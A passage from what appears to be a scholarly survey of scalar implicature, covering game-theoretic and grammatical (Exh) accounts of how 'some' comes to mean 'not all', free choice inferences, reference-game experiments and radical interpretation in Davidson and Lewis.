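If the long phrase didn't lower Mary's payoff, the second plan would be worth 1 in both columns and would weakly dominate all the others. Because it does, the second plan doesn't dominate the first, since Mary might do better with plain "some" if she left some cake. The plans in which she says "some" after finishing the cake are still dominated, so she deletes them. Kay can then take "some" to mean "some but not all", and Mary no longer has any reason to use the long phrase. Benz and Stevens's version of the game also has an equilibrium in which "some" conveys "all" and the long phrase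 conveys "some but not all". Deleting the dominated plans removes it.

The remedy works only if "all" takes no more effort to say than "some". That assumption is harmless for two one-syllable words, but "seven" takes slightly more effort than "six". If that difference counted, a speaker who knew that seven people came could not rule out saying "six", and deletion would stop. Yet "six people came" conveys "not seven" as readily as "seven people came" conveys "not eight". Rothschild could reply that people ignore such tiny differences, but he would then need to explain why they do not ignore the difference between "some" and "some but not all".

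A more serious problem arises when Mary may not know the whole truth. In the children's party example, if Kay thinks it equally likely that Mary stayed until the end or left early, and her prior that there was cake left is 0.7, plain "some" can raise her credence to 0.82 at most, because Mary may have left early. If Mary knows that the children left some, she therefore does better with the long phrase, which guarantees her 0.9. Only an ignorant Mary then says "some", so the word comes to convey "I don't know whether they finished it".

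Rothschild concludes that unless the hearer assumes the speaker is an expert, the speaker will never use "some" to mean "some but not all". This is a little too strong for payoffs of exactly 1 and 0.9. If Kay is at least 74 per cent sure that Mary knows, "some" can raise Kay's credence to 0.9 or more. Mary can then reasonably use either "some" or "some but not all", depending on which she thinks Kay expects.

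The lower the cost, the surer Kay has to be that Mary knows. If the long phrase costs only 0.01, she has to be about 98 per cent sure. But Rothschild has good reason to keep the cost small, since cooperative people do not withhold useful information to save a few words. He remarks that monosyllabic teenagers do this to show that they are not cooperating. So the cost has to be low enough for a cooperative speaker but high enough to outweigh any doubt Kay has about what Mary knows.

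### Restricting the alternatives

The other remedy is to leave "some but not all" out of the game. Horn's scales do this by listing which words compete. Rothschild suggests that grammar may limit the competition between words, in which case leaving out the phrase would not be arbitrary. But a derivation that relies on such a limit depends on more than rationality and literal meaning.

Roni Katzir proposed a general rule in 2007 to replace the lists. A sentence can be an alternative only if its structure is no more complex than that of the sentence the speaker used. Replacing "some" with "all" does not make a sentence more complex, but adding "but not all" does. In *On the characterization of alternatives* (2011), Fox and Katzir argue that words such as "only" draw on the same alternatives as scalar implicatures. On their account, context can narrow the set but cannot remove just one of two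 symmetric alternatives, so sentence structure must determine which one counts.

Feinmann (2025) argues in *On breaking symmetry by complexity* that this rule admits too many alternatives. "Julia murdered Jane" is no more complex than "Julia killed Jane", but "killed" does not convey "did not murder". Likewise, "laptop" is no more complex than "computer", but "bought a computer" does not convey "did not buy a laptop". Relevance does not seem to explain why these cases differ from "some" and "all". If someone asks whether Julia has eaten all of the cookies, "No, she ate some of them" is a natural answer. If someone asks whether she has bought a laptop, "No, she bought a computer" is odd.

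Feinmann's examples are equally problematic for game-theoretic accounts. Suppose a speaker knows whether Julia bought a laptop or some other computer and can say either "laptop" or "computer". This game has the same structure as the some/all game, so deletion predicts that "computer" will convey "not a laptop". Adding a word for the other kind of computer restores the symmetry, but then an informed speaker should never say "computer". Feinmann makes the same point about Katzir's rule, which in that case would wrongly predict that anyone who says "computer" does not know which kind Julia bought.

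Katzir's rule may also exclude too many alternatives. Bernhard Schwarz and Michael Wagner (2024), in *Symmetry resolution and blocking*, consider someone who asks exactly what a detective has concluded and hears that she concluded that Jed stole some of the books. A third person can object, "No! The detective also concluded that Jed did not steal all of the books!" The objection makes sense only if the answer suggested that the detective had not concluded this. But the sentence the hearer must have ruled out contains an extra "not", so it would not be an alternative under the rule.

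Schwarz and Wagner instead restrict the result of the inference. A sentence cannot acquire a stronger meaning that a no more complex sentence already has literally. "Some players responded" cannot come to mean that all of them did, because "All players responded" already means that and is just as short. It can come to mean that some but not all responded, because expressing this literally takes more words.

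The game with costs offers a rationale for this condition. If Mary finished the cake, she has a sentence that is both safe and low-cost, so she has no use for "some". If she left some of it, her only safe sentence costs more, so she has a reason to use "some" if Kay will understand it. The parallel holds only while Kay is sure that Mary knows which is the case. The condition also does not explain Feinmann's examples, since English has no equally simple way to say "killed but did not murder".

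The debate over symmetry is still open. *Resolving symmetry without constraining alternatives* combines the blocking condition with context, although Fox and Katzir had argued that context could not break the symmetry. *Revisiting the role of structural complexity in symmetry breaking* tries replacing complexity with similarity to the original sentence, only where two alternatives would otherwise cancel out, but concludes that this does not entirely succeed.

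### More states of knowledge than sentences

Even when everyone agrees on the alternatives, they may not be enough to express everything that a speaker might know. In the earlier paper on The Grice Club, Rothschild considers "Some of the students answered some of the questions". If a speaker can replace either "some" with "all", she has four sentences. But there are five relevant states of belief:

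| What the speaker believes | Sentence under Quantity | Sentence under a rival plan |
|---|---|---|
| only that some students answered some questions | "some … some" | "some … some" |
| that all students answered some questions | "all … some" | "all … some" |
| that some students answered all questions | "some … all" | "some … all" |
| both of the last two, but not that all answered all | "all … some" or "some … all", at random | "some … some" |
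| that all students answered all questions | "all … all" | "all … all" |

Both plans are perfect Bayesian equilibria. Deletion shows that a speaker who believes the strongest sentence should use it, but it can't go further, because the hearer might interpret each of the other three sentences in several ways. The rival plan can even have the higher expected payoff. If the five states are equally likely and both players' payoff is the hearer's credence in the speaker's actual state, the expected payoff is about 0.73 for the plan that follows Quantity and 0.8 for the rival.

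Rothschild concludes that a speaker who wants to be informative has no special reason to choose the strongest sentence here. If people do choose it, they need Quantity as a convention to coordinate on. He adds that a longer list of alternatives would change the result, but the symmetry problem shows that the list has to be short. This seriously limits the project of replacing the maxim with rationality, since sentences with two scalar words are not rare.

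### When interests conflict

All the games so far in this section give Mary and Kay the same payoffs. Suppose instead that Mary is embarrassed about eating so much. She gets 1 if Kay concludes that there is cake left, whether or not there is, while Kay still wants to be right. Mary can still say only what is true. If she finished the cake, "all" gives her 0 for certain and "some" may give her 1, so weak dominance now favours "some". Kay therefore hears "some" whether or not Mary finished the cake, and learns nothing from it.

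Now suppose that Mary is in a cake-eating contest and wants Kay to think that she ate everything. If she did, "all" guarantees her a payoff of 1, so she says it. Kay can therefore infer from "some" that Mary did not finish, although Mary would much rather Kay did not infer this. The sellers who disclosed evidence about their assets were in a similar position. So the inference does not require full cooperation, only that a speaker who could truthfully say "all" would want the hearer to know it. But the truth constraint matters more here, because a contestant who was free to lie would say "all" however much she ate.

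*Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019) discusses a puzzle raised by the example of the embarrassed Mary. If both sides know that their interests are opposed, a rational hearer will not believe the implicature, so a rational speaker will not try to mislead her with it. People may still try if their reasoning stops after a step or two, as in the IBR model.

To see how speakers behave, Franke and colleagues had 103 people play a card game online. On each round, a participant saw one card with a green border and one with a red border, and chose one of three phrases to complete the sentence "The green card is the card where…". A partner who could not see the borders then tried to pick the green card. Participants thought that the partner was another person, but it was a computer program. They played in one of three conditions:

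- **Cooperative (39 people):** Participants won if the partner picked the green card, so they did best to describe it.
- **Unstrategic opponent (33 people):** Participants won if the partner picked the red card. The partner took every description at face value, so they did best to describe the red card.
- **Strategic opponent (31 people):** Participants again won if the partner picked the red card, but this partner always did the opposite of what the description suggested. They therefore did best to describe the green card, as a double bluff.

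In some rounds, participants could mislead only by saying something false, because the phrases used "all" or "none". In others, they could mislead with an implicature. "Some of the objects are keys" might be literally true of both cards but suggest the one on which only some were keys. Other phrases used number words or ad hoc scales, in which the context supplies the alternatives. For example, saying that all of the objects in the top row are blue suggests that those in the bottom row are not.

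Before the 36 test rounds, participants had 18 practice rounds with feedback, from which they could learn how the partner behaved. All 39 people in the cooperative condition made the best choice in at least half of the practice rounds, as did 19 of the 33 with an unstrategic opponent and 19 of the 31 with a strategic one. Franke and colleagues then excluded those who did badly on a separate test of judging sentences true or false, which left 70 of these successful learners. In every condition, their most common choice was the phrase that would win. Speakers can therefore use the "not all" inference to deceive a hearer they expect to draw it.

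In all three conditions, people chose the winning phrase as reliably with number words as with "all" and "none". They were usually less reliable with "some" and ad hoc scales, though with a cooperative partner they did better with "some" than with the ad hoc phrases. The differences shrank among the 25 successful learners who expected their partner to reject sentences like "Some trouts are fish". These people used all five kinds of phrase equally well against an unstrategic opponent, and did worse only with the ad hoc phrases against a strategic one.

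Franke and colleagues conclude that "five" literally means exactly five, contrary to Goodman and Stuhlmüller's reading of their own results. Research on lying also supports this view. When Ryan Doran and co-workers asked people to judge sentences whose implicatures were false, the participants counted the implicature as part of what the sentence said 53 per cent of the time for number words, but only 32 per cent for words like "some" and "most". Games that derive "exactly three" from "at least three" may therefore be deriving something that is already part of the word's meaning.

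The card game is weaker evidence about fully rational opponents. The main analysis includes only participants who learned to predict a partner with a fixed habit, and almost half of the participants in the two competitive conditions did not. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that some of those excluded may have understood the game and chosen at random to hide their strategy. When interests are completely opposed, an unpredictable speaker reveals nothing. Hearers seem to reason in a similar way when they do not know an opponent's strategy. In a related card game of Dulcinati's, they treated both the assertions and the implicatures of uncooperative speakers as false about half of the time.

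## Grammar as a rival source of "not all"

Every derivation so far gives "I ate some of the cake" a single literal meaning and has Kay infer "not all" from Mary's choice of words. The rival view is that the sentence has two literal meanings, because English contains a silent word that works much like "only". If Mary's sentence contains the silent word, "not all" is part of its literal meaning.

### A silent "only"

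The linguist Gennaro Chierchia proposed a theory of this kind in 2004. Chierchia, Danny Fox and Benjamin Spector argued for it in a 2012 handbook chapter. Linguists often write the silent word as Exh, for "exhaustive". In its simplest form, Exh(S) is true if and only if S is true and every alternative that S does not entail is false.

The only relevant alternative to "I ate some of the cake" is "I ate all of the cake", which the "some" sentence does not entail. Exh("I ate some of the cake") is therefore true only if Mary ate some but not all of the cake. Without Exh, the sentence is true of both types of Mary. Kay can get from the structure with Exh to "not all" without a theory of Mary's motives, but she still has to decide which structure Mary had in mind.

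The simple definition fails for "Mary ate the cake or the pie". Its alternatives are "Mary ate the cake", "Mary ate the pie" and "Mary ate both", and denying all three would contradict the sentence. Fox's remedy is a condition called innocent exclusion, which Fox and Katzir (2020) explain in *Notes on iterated rationality models of scalar implicatures*. Under this condition, Exh denies only the alternatives that belong to every maximal set of alternatives that can all be false while the sentence is true. Here the maximal sets are {cake, both} and {pie, both}, so Exh denies only "both".

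The theory needs rules for where Exh may appear. If Exh appears under the "not" of "It is not likely to rain", the sentence means that rain is not "likely but not certain", and so is true if rain is certain. People rarely understand it that way. Chierchia, Fox and Spector therefore allow Exh only where it makes the whole sentence stronger, while Giorgio Magri puts it everywhere but gives it no effect when the stronger alternative is irrelevant. Van Tiel objects that such rules are stipulations, whereas Grice's principles rest on general assumptions about cooperative behaviour. The objection is fair, but the game-theoretic accounts also depend on stipulations, including the truth constraint and a short list of alternatives.

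The theory's defenders still rely on Gricean reasoning to explain how "some" can convey that the speaker does not know whether "all" is true, because Exh cannot produce that inference.

### Inferences inside larger sentences

In a signalling game, the speaker sends a whole sentence and the hearer asks why she sent that one. Exh can attach to part of a sentence, so the two approaches differ most clearly when "some" or "or" is embedded in a larger sentence.

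Suppose a menu says that if you take salad or dessert you pay $20, and that if you take both there is a surcharge. The first "if" clause has to mean "salad or dessert but not both". Chierchia (2017), in *Scalar Implicatures and Their Interface with Grammar*, argues that Gricean reasoning cannot easily explain this, because it would have to treat the "if" clause as a separate utterance. Van Tiel replies that such readings require stress on "or" and an explicit contrast with "both". Stress and contrast can also narrow the meaning of words that have no scalar implicature, as in "This is not a car, it is a Ferrari", so such readings may involve a different process.

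Other cases need only an extra assumption. "Kay believes that Mary ate some of the cake" often suggests that Kay believes Mary left some. Ordinary Gricean reasoning gives the weaker conclusion that Kay does not believe Mary ate it all. The stronger conclusion follows if Kay has an opinion about whether she did.

"All the students heard some of the Verdi operas" is a harder case. The obvious alternative is "All the students heard all of them", and denying it leaves open that several students heard every opera. Placing Exh below "all the students" gives the stronger reading that no student heard them all. Bart Geurts and Nausicaa Pouscoulous (2009) asked people whether that stronger conclusion follows, and 27 per cent said yes. Over 90 per cent accepted the inference from "Fred heard some of the Verdi operas" to "Fred did not hear all of them".

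In another of their experiments, participants judged sentences against pictures of squares with lines running to circles. In one picture, the top square was connected to all of the circles and the other squares to only some of them. Participants who understood "some" as "some but not all" should have rejected the claim that all the squares were connected to some of the circles, but nobody did. Later experiments found higher rates of this reading, but mostly well below 50 per cent.

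These results are a problem for the claim by Chierchia, Fox and Spector that embedded inferences occur "freely and systematically", but they do not show that the readings are impossible. Emmanuel Chemla and Spector (2011) found these readings more often, though Geurts and van Tiel later reported that participants in that experiment became more likely to give answers reflecting them as they saw the same sentences and pictures again.

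Iterated weak dominance can also reach the strong reading in one situation, where everyone already knows that each student heard at least one opera and the speaker could have said "Some of the students heard all of the operas". A speaker who knows that all the students heard all of the operas says so, and "Some … all" then conveys that only some students did. A speaker who knows that only some did will use it, which leaves "All … some" for the case in which no student heard every opera.

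No game with the truth constraint can do the same for "Exactly two squares are connected to some of the circles". Suppose two squares are connected to some but not all of the circles, and a third is connected to all of them. The sentence is literally false, since three squares are connected to some of the circles, but it is true if "some" means "some but not all". A speaker who can send only literally true messages cannot use it here. Evidence that people accept such sentences in cases like this would therefore strongly support embedded Exh, or at least count against a fixed literal meaning for "some".

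The evidence is mixed. In Geurts and Pouscoulous's experiment, nobody accepted the "exactly two" sentence in such a picture. But across studies, van Tiel finds the highest rates of embedded readings with "exactly one" and the lowest with "every", even though "every" is the only case where theorists who believe in Exh agree that such readings should be possible. Van Tiel suggests that "exactly one" draws attention to a contrast between one individual and the rest, which encourages the narrower sense of "some". In support, van Tiel and co-workers (2018) found the readings especially robust when the pictures made the contrast stand out.

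Another argument starts from an observation that James Hurford made in 1974. "John lives in Paris or France" sounds odd, apparently because anyone who lives in Paris lives in France, so "Paris" adds nothing. Yet "Mary ate some or all of the cake" sounds natural, even though anyone who ate all of it ate some. If Exh attaches to "some", the sentence means "some but not all, or all", and neither part is redundant.

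This case exposes a limit of the rational speech act model. "Some" and "some or all" are literally true of the same types, so a literal listener reacts to them identically. Write m for "some", m′ for "some or all", and c for their costs. The speaker's probabilities for the two then satisfy

S₁(m | t) / S₁(m′ | t) = exp(λ × [c(m′) − c(m)])

for every type t. The longer phrase is less frequent, but by the same factor whatever the speaker knows, so a listener learns exactly the same from either. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, describe inferences of this sort as a more fundamental challenge to such models than the ones on which earlier work had concentrated. Iterated weak dominance has the same trouble, as it does with any two expressions that are true in the same situations.

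### Hints from a game-show host

Fox (2014) argued that "not both" survives even when nobody expects the speaker to be fully informative. In his example, a game show host knows which five of 100 boxes contain a million dollars each, and may give only partial hints. She says, "There is money in box 20 or 25." Nobody concludes that she doesn't know which of the two has money, but according to Fox, contestants do conclude that they don't both have it, and could complain of a false hint if they did.

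Grice explained the missing ignorance inference by saying that Quantity is not in force in such games. But without Quantity, the usual derivation of "not both" also fails. A simple game model doesn't derive it either. If the host may not name a box outright, she can say "box 20 or 25" whether one of them has money or both do, so the contestant can't infer that only one does. Exh yields "not both" without any assumption about how helpful the host is.

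Marty, Romoli and colleagues, in *Implicating in semi-cooperative contexts*, tested Fox's judgement with 202 people. Participants read that a host had said there was money in box 20 or box 25, and that the previous contestant had opened box 20 and found money. They then chose between box 25 and any other box. Someone who had understood "not both" should avoid box 25. But people might also avoid it because they think game shows don't give money away easily, so other participants played a version in which some boxes released slime over celebrities. In that version, if box 20 had released slime, someone who had understood "not both" should see box 25 as the safe choice.

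| Game | Choices that fit "not both" after "20 or 25" | After "20 or 25, or both" |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 74% | 36% |
| Slime | 74% | 24% |

Other participants read that the previous contestants had been *unaware* that there was money, or slime, in one box or the other. The pattern was the same, with 73 versus 30 per cent for money and 61 versus 20 per cent for slime.

These figures make it hard to dismiss Fox's judgement, and the slime game makes it unlikely that ideas about prize money explain the whole effect. Van Tiel proposes that a host follows a different maxim, to keep the contestant guessing, and that contestants reason from this. But a host who said "20 or 25" when both had money would also keep them guessing, so the maxim does not seem to be enough.

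Marty and colleagues offer a more detailed Gricean reply. They restate Quantity so that a speaker should use the stronger sentence if she believes it and is *willing to say it*. The host is unwilling to say that there is money in box 20, so hearers can't tell from her silence whether she believes it. For "both", hearers also assume that she either believes it and is willing to say it, or believes its denial and is willing to say that. She cannot be willing to say "both", because that would give away two locations. So she must believe "not both", which she can reveal without breaking the rules.

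This derives the right pattern, but hearers need a reason to make the added assumption, since the host might believe "both" and not say so. Marty and colleagues say that hearers tend to strengthen an interpretation as far as the context allows. They note that defenders of Exh need a similar preference to explain why people choose the stronger structure, so neither side has an advantage on this point.

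### Free choice

A guest who is told "You may take an apple or a pear" normally infers that she may take either one, which is called a free choice inference. Logically, the sentence requires only that she may take at least one of them, so it would be true even if pears were off limits. The inference is a demanding test because it strengthens "or" towards "and", whereas scalar implicatures usually add "not both" to "or".

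Ordinary Quantity reasoning gives a contradiction when a host tells a guest, "You may take an apple or a pear." The host could have said "You may take an apple" or "You may take a pear", and each is more informative than what she said. If both are false, the guest may take neither fruit, and the host's sentence is false too. Angelika Kratzer and Junko Shimoyama (2002) noticed that the problem disappears if the guest denies the *strengthened* versions of these alternatives, "You may take an apple but not a pear" and "You may take a pear but not an apple". If the guest may take at least one of the fruits, and both strengthened alternatives are false, the guest may take either.

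**Fox's derivation** (2007) puts two copies of Exh on the sentence.

1. The inner Exh tries to deny "You may take an apple" and "You may take a pear". One can deny either of them but not both, so neither belongs to every largest set, and Exh changes nothing.
2. The alternatives also receive an inner Exh. "You may take an apple" becomes "You may take an apple but no pear", and "You may take a pear" becomes "You may take a pear but no apple".
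3. The outer Exh compares the sentence with these strengthened alternatives. Both can be false together without contradicting the sentence, so it denies both.
4. The guest may take at least one fruit, and it is not the case that only one kind is open to her. So she may take either.

Moshe Bar-Lev and Fox later replaced the double Exh with a single one that works in two stages. It first negates what it can, as before, then affirms every remaining alternative it can without contradiction or arbitrary choice. For the fruit sentence, it negates nothing and affirms both alternatives.

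Franke's derivation, in *Free Choice from Iterated Best Response*, uses iterated best response. It considers three equally likely situations: the guest may take only apples, only pears, or either. The speaker can say "apple", "pear" or "apple or pear", and both players want the hearer to identify the situation.

0. A literal hearer picks at random among the situations in which a sentence is true. "Apple" fits two of them, "pear" fits two and "apple or pear" fits all three.
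1. A speaker replies to this hearer. If only apples are available, she says "apple", which gives her an even chance of being understood, against one in three for "apple or pear". If only pears are available, she says "pear". If the guest may take either, "apple" and "pear" are equally good, so she picks one at random.
2. A hearer replies to that speaker. "Apple" always comes from a speaker who means only apples, and half the time from one who means either, so he takes it to mean only apples. He takes "pear" to mean only pears. He never expects to hear "apple or pear", so if he does, he assumes only that it is true and guesses among all three situations.
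3. The next speaker still says "apple" for only apples and "pear" for only pears. If the guest may take either, those words would now mislead the hearer, while "apple or pear" gives her one chance in three. So she says "apple or pear".
4. The next hearer takes "apple or pear" to mean that the guest may take either, and nothing changes after that.

Both derivations first strengthen the simple alternatives and then use the result to strengthen "or". Franke presents his derivation as evidence that such nested reasoning doesn't require a silent word in the grammar. Iterated weak dominance cannot begin, because none of the three sentences is true in only one situation.

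### What the derivation by reasoning needs

Schwarz points out that Franke's account requires the hearer to consider "only apples" and "only pears" exactly equally likely. If the reasoning starts from a speaker who picks at random among true sentences, a hearer of "apple or pear" assigns probability 3/8 to only apples, 3/8 to only pears and 1/4 to either. Franke's hearer breaks the tie at random, so the sentence can still acquire its later meaning. If pears were even slightly more likely beforehand, the hearer would take "apple or pear" to mean only pears, and so would every later hearer.

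Fox and Katzir find this prediction plainly wrong. If a mother tells her daughter that she may take the Ford or the Porsche tonight, the daughter can choose either car, even though permission to take only the Ford may be somewhat more likely than permission to take only the Porsche. Iterated reasoning goes wrong here with even the smallest difference in prior probability, whereas with "some" and "all" it goes wrong only when the prior is heavily skewed.

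Schwarz also objects to how Franke treats a speaker who, at an early stage, wants to convey "either" but has no sentence that would do it. Franke has her choose at random among all three sentences. If she preferred shorter sentences, or could stay silent, "apple or pear" would never acquire its meaning. A preference for shorter sentences is less of a problem in the version that starts from a literal hearer, because at step 3 "apple or pear" gives the speaker a one-in-three chance of being understood, while the shorter sentences give her none. Silence would still be a problem if the hearer responded to it by guessing among the three situations.

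The number of options matters too. In the short paper, Franke claims that the method extends to any number of options, settling two-way choices after single ones, then three-way choices, and so on. Schwarz disagrees, as do Fox and Katzir, and all three report that Franke concedes the difficulty in the longer 2011 paper.

Fox and Katzir add a third dessert, as in "You may eat the cake, the ice cream or the fruit." There are now seven sentences and seven situations in which at least one of them is true. "You may eat the cake" comes to mean that the guest may eat only the cake, and likewise for the other two desserts. That leaves the sentences with "or" and the situations in which the guest may eat two or three desserts. Every remaining sentence is true in every remaining situation, and a speaker who picks a true sentence at random uses each with probability 1/6 if two desserts are allowed and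 1/7 if all three are. The reasoning therefore has no basis for giving these sentences different meanings and can go no further.

A repair like the one Franke sketches would pair two-way "or" sentences with situations where two desserts are allowed and leave the three-way sentence for when all three are. But Fox and Katzir consider someone who asks which of the three desserts she may eat and is told "the cake or the ice cream". She concludes that she may eat either of those and not the fruit. On the repaired account, the answer would mean only that she may eat some two of the three. Bar-Lev and Fox's version of Exh gives the right result in both cases without modification, since it negates "fruit" and asserts the other two.

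Free choice only partly favours the grammatical account. "You may take an apple, or you may take a pear" also suggests a choice, although "or" now joins two whole sentences. Van Tiel notes that neither side easily explains this, because negating the alternative "You may take an apple, and you may take a pear" would contradict the inference. Chemla (2009) found that "Everyone may take an apple or a pear" suggests that each person may choose. Embedded Exh explains this directly. Gricean reasoning alone does not rule out that some people may take only apples and the others only pears, so it explains the inference only if hearers assume that everyone has the same options. Van Tiel proposes testing whether people would accept the sentence when the options differ in this way, which would show whether the inference depends on that assumption.

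### Fox and Katzir's general case

Fox and Katzir argue that free choice is the best evidence for models of iterated reasoning, since most theories can derive "not all" from "some". If the models cannot derive free choice, they see no empirical reason to prefer them. They add that Exh helps explain other things the reasoning models do not cover, including the meaning of questions and the distribution of words like "any".

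Fox and Katzir also dispute what Goodman and Stuhlmüller concluded from their experiment with Laura's letters, that an inference sensitive to a speaker's knowledge cannot come from a separate language faculty. They draw a comparison with the sentence "Kim saw the student with the telescope". People's expectations affect whether they think Kim or the student has the telescope, but nobody concludes that syntax contains probabilities. Likewise, Fox and Katzir argue, beliefs about Laura may affect whether hearers adopt a structure with Exh, but Exh itself does not depend on those beliefs. They think a parent who says "I like some of my children" conveys "not all", however unlikely it is that the parent dislikes any of them.

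This defence makes the theory harder to refute with data about priors and knowledge, because almost any such effect could come from the choice of structure. But the linguist Irene Heim noticed that Laura's use of "one" does not behave as though it contained "only". After looking at two of the three letters, Laura can say that one has a check, and hearers allow that the unseen letter may have one too. "Only one of the letters has a check" would rule that out. Fox and Katzir answer by adding another silent element, meaning roughly "I know that", over which Exh can take scope. The sentence then amounts to "I only know that one has a check". This works, but it puts the speaker's knowledge into the grammar, and part of the theory's appeal was that it kept such things out.

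### Crates of fruit

If reasoning about speakers alone can strengthen a sentence, it should sometimes do so where Exh cannot. Asherov, Fox and Katzir (2021), in *Reference games and the nature of exhaustification*, look for such cases in reference games, restating earlier experiments with crates of fruit instead of faces with hats and glasses. A speaker asks for "the crate with a banana", and the listener must pick one.

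| | Crate 1 | Crate 2 | Crate 3 | People choosing crate 2 | RSA's credence in crate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | empty | banana | banana, apple | 75% | 0.75 |
| Game B | pear | banana, pear | banana, apple | 52% | 0.60 |

The percentages come from Adam Vogel and colleagues (2014), who gave each participant a single trial. The last column gives the predictions of the basic RSA model with equal priors, no costs and λ = 1.

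In game A, "banana and nothing else" fits crate 2. In game B, it fits no crate, so Exh does not help. Iterated reasoning should still lead listeners to crate 2, because anyone who meant crate 3 would say "apple". But people did little better than chance at choosing between the two crates with bananas. Vogel and colleagues suggested that people can manage only one step of reasoning, and that game B requires two.

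Asherov and colleagues answer with a third game, in which crate 2 holds a banana and a pear and crate 3 holds a banana, an apple and an orange. A speaker who picks a true word at random says "banana" half the time for crate 2 and a third of the time for crate 3, so one step of reasoning favours crate 2. They judge that the request remains unclear, but do not report an experiment testing this.

The argument is strongest against models in which a hearer picks a single interpretation. RSA makes only a weak prediction in game B, and its figures are close to those observed if people choose in proportion to their credence. A variation on the third game is a bigger problem for RSA. If crate 3 holds a banana, a pear and one other fruit, Asherov and colleagues find "the crate with a banana and a pear" a good way to ask for crate 2 and "the crate with a banana" a bad one. Provided crate 1 has neither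 fruit, both descriptions are literally true of crates 2 and 3 only, so RSA cannot treat them differently. Exh can, because only crate 2 holds a banana, a pear and nothing else. An experiment on these two descriptions would be a better test than game B.

### Reasoning about which meaning is in use

Several modellers have responded by dropping the assumption that literal meaning is fixed before reasoning begins. In the lexical uncertainty model of Bergen and colleagues, speaker and listener start out unsure exactly what the words mean, and the listener infers the meaning along with the facts. The uncertainty has to concern single words, because the meanings of larger phrases must still follow from the meanings of their parts.

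A small example shows how this helps with "some or all". Suppose Mary watched the children eat the cake. With probability 1/4 she knows that they left some, with probability 1/4 she knows that they finished it, and with probability 1/2 she does not know, in which case both outcomes are equally likely. "Some" has either its usual literal meaning or the meaning "some but not all", with equal probability. Let λ be 1 and all message costs be 0.

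If "some" means "some but not all", Mary cannot safely say it when she does not know whether "all" is true, but she can still say "some or all". Kay averages over the two meanings of "some", and her credence that Mary does not know is 0.41 after "some" and 0.68 after "some or all". If "some" could only have its usual literal meaning, her credence would be 0.57 after either phrase. "Some or all" therefore conveys ignorance, even though its literal meaning is the same whichever meaning "some" has.

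The same calculation applies to uncertainty about structure, since a sentence with Exh is true here in the same cases as one with a stronger "some". In the earlier example, Mary ate the cake herself and can say "some" or "all". If Kay thinks Mary is equally likely to be using the sentence with or without Exh, Kay's credence in "not all" after "some" rises from 0.75 to 0.86 when her prior for "not all" is 0.5, and from 0.19 to 0.32 when it is 0.1. The possibility of Exh strengthens the inference, but the inference still depends on the prior.

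The two proposals differ in longer sentences, where Exh can attach in several places without changing the meaning of any word. Fox and Katzir report that later work found empirical shortcomings in lexical uncertainty as an account of embedded inferences. Michael Franke and Leon Bergen, and separately Lucas Champollion and co-workers, moved to models in which grammar supplies readings with and without Exh and the listener reasons about which one the speaker intends. Franke and Bergen's 2020 paper in *Language* uses statistical modelling to study such readings. Both groups conclude that models of iterated reasoning work better when the grammar includes Exh.

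The sandwich experiment by Cremers and colleagues also suggests this, since the version of RSA that performed best in it treats "the sandwich" as ambiguous between its literal meaning and "only the sandwich".

Fox and Katzir accept the use of reasoning to choose among structures. But Asherov and colleagues point out that a model of this kind can still strengthen meanings without Exh. Unless something prevents it, a listener can start from the structure without Exh and conclude that "banana" means crate 2 in game B. They suggest that people may consider every sentence of the language when they reason about a speaker, but only a restricted set when they interpret Exh. The symmetry problem would then stop reasoning from strengthening anything, because a cooperative speaker could always use a longer sentence that expresses exactly what she means.

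If that is right, reasoning about speakers would help Kay choose between the two structures of Mary's sentence, but without Exh it could never take her from "some" to "not all". Van Tiel, in a chapter covering work up to 2025, concludes instead that the evidence still favours a broadly Gricean explanation, partly because embedded inferences have proved weak in experiments. The chapter treats universal free choice as a challenge whose seriousness is still uncertain.

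## Radical interpretation: recovering literal meaning from use

Defenders of Exh and defenders of Gricean reasoning agree that the literal meaning of "some" is compatible with "all", but disagree about how Mary's sentence comes to convey more than its literal meaning. Neither side can observe literal meaning directly. A child learning English hears what people say and sees the circumstances in which they say it, and nearly everyone the child hears say "I ate some of the cake" has left some. On that evidence, "some but not all" is a good guess at what "some" means.

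Philosophers have studied a purer version of the child's problem, which they call radical interpretation. The task is to work out what words mean from behaviour and circumstances alone. The American philosopher Donald Davidson adapted the name from Quine's "radical translation", in which a linguist tries to translate a language that no outsider has ever learned.

### Davidson: the sentences people hold true

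In his 1973 paper "Radical Interpretation", Davidson imagines a man called Kurt who says "Es regnet". We know that Kurt has said that it is raining, and Davidson asks what knowledge would let an interpreter work this out. His answer is a theory that gives the conditions under which each sentence of Kurt's language is true. It should imply, for example, that "Es regnet" is true when Kurt says it if and only if it is raining near him at the time. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to build such theories for formal languages, deriving the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences from a finite list of words and rules. Davidson claimed that a suitably modified theory of this type can serve as a theory of meaning, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains.

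The interpreter's evidence is which sentences Kurt and his neighbours hold true, and in what circumstances. Davidson thought the interpreter could recognise that someone holds a sentence true before knowing what it means. If they mostly hold "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby, she has some support for the theory.

A person holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. Kurt might hold "Es regnet" true on a dry day because he has mistaken a lawn sprinkler for rain, or because the sentence means something else. Davidson's *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) concludes that a theory of interpretation has to assign meanings and beliefs simultaneously. He compares this with decision theory. Someone who bets on a horse may think that it will probably win, or may care a great deal about the prize, and we can't tell which from a single bet.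 A long series of choices can separate the two. To get started, the interpreter follows the principle of charity and assumes that the speakers are right, by her own standards, about most things.

Evidence about which sentences speakers hold true would settle what "some" means, if the interpreter could get it. If Mary finished the cake, she holds "I ate some of the cake" true, even though she would not say it to Kay. The obvious way to find out what she holds true is to ask her, but whatever produces "not all" in conversation evidently also affects people's judgments of what is true. In 2001 the psychologist Ira Noveck asked French speakers whether they agreed with sentences like "Some giraffes have long necks". About 89 per cent of eight-year-olds agreed, but only 41 per cent of adults did.

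### Lewis and Karl

Lewis (1974) takes on a more ambitious problem in *Radical Interpretation*. He supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what sounds he makes and what has happened to him, but nothing about his mind or his language. We want to know what Karl believes and desires, expressed both in our language and in his, and what his sentences mean. Lewis asks how, and to what extent, the physical facts determine these other facts, not how anyone could discover them in practice. He answers that they do so through six principles that are part of our common-sense understanding of persons.

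- **Charity:** Karl believes and wants roughly what we would have believed and wanted in his place, including the mistakes that we would have made with his evidence and training.
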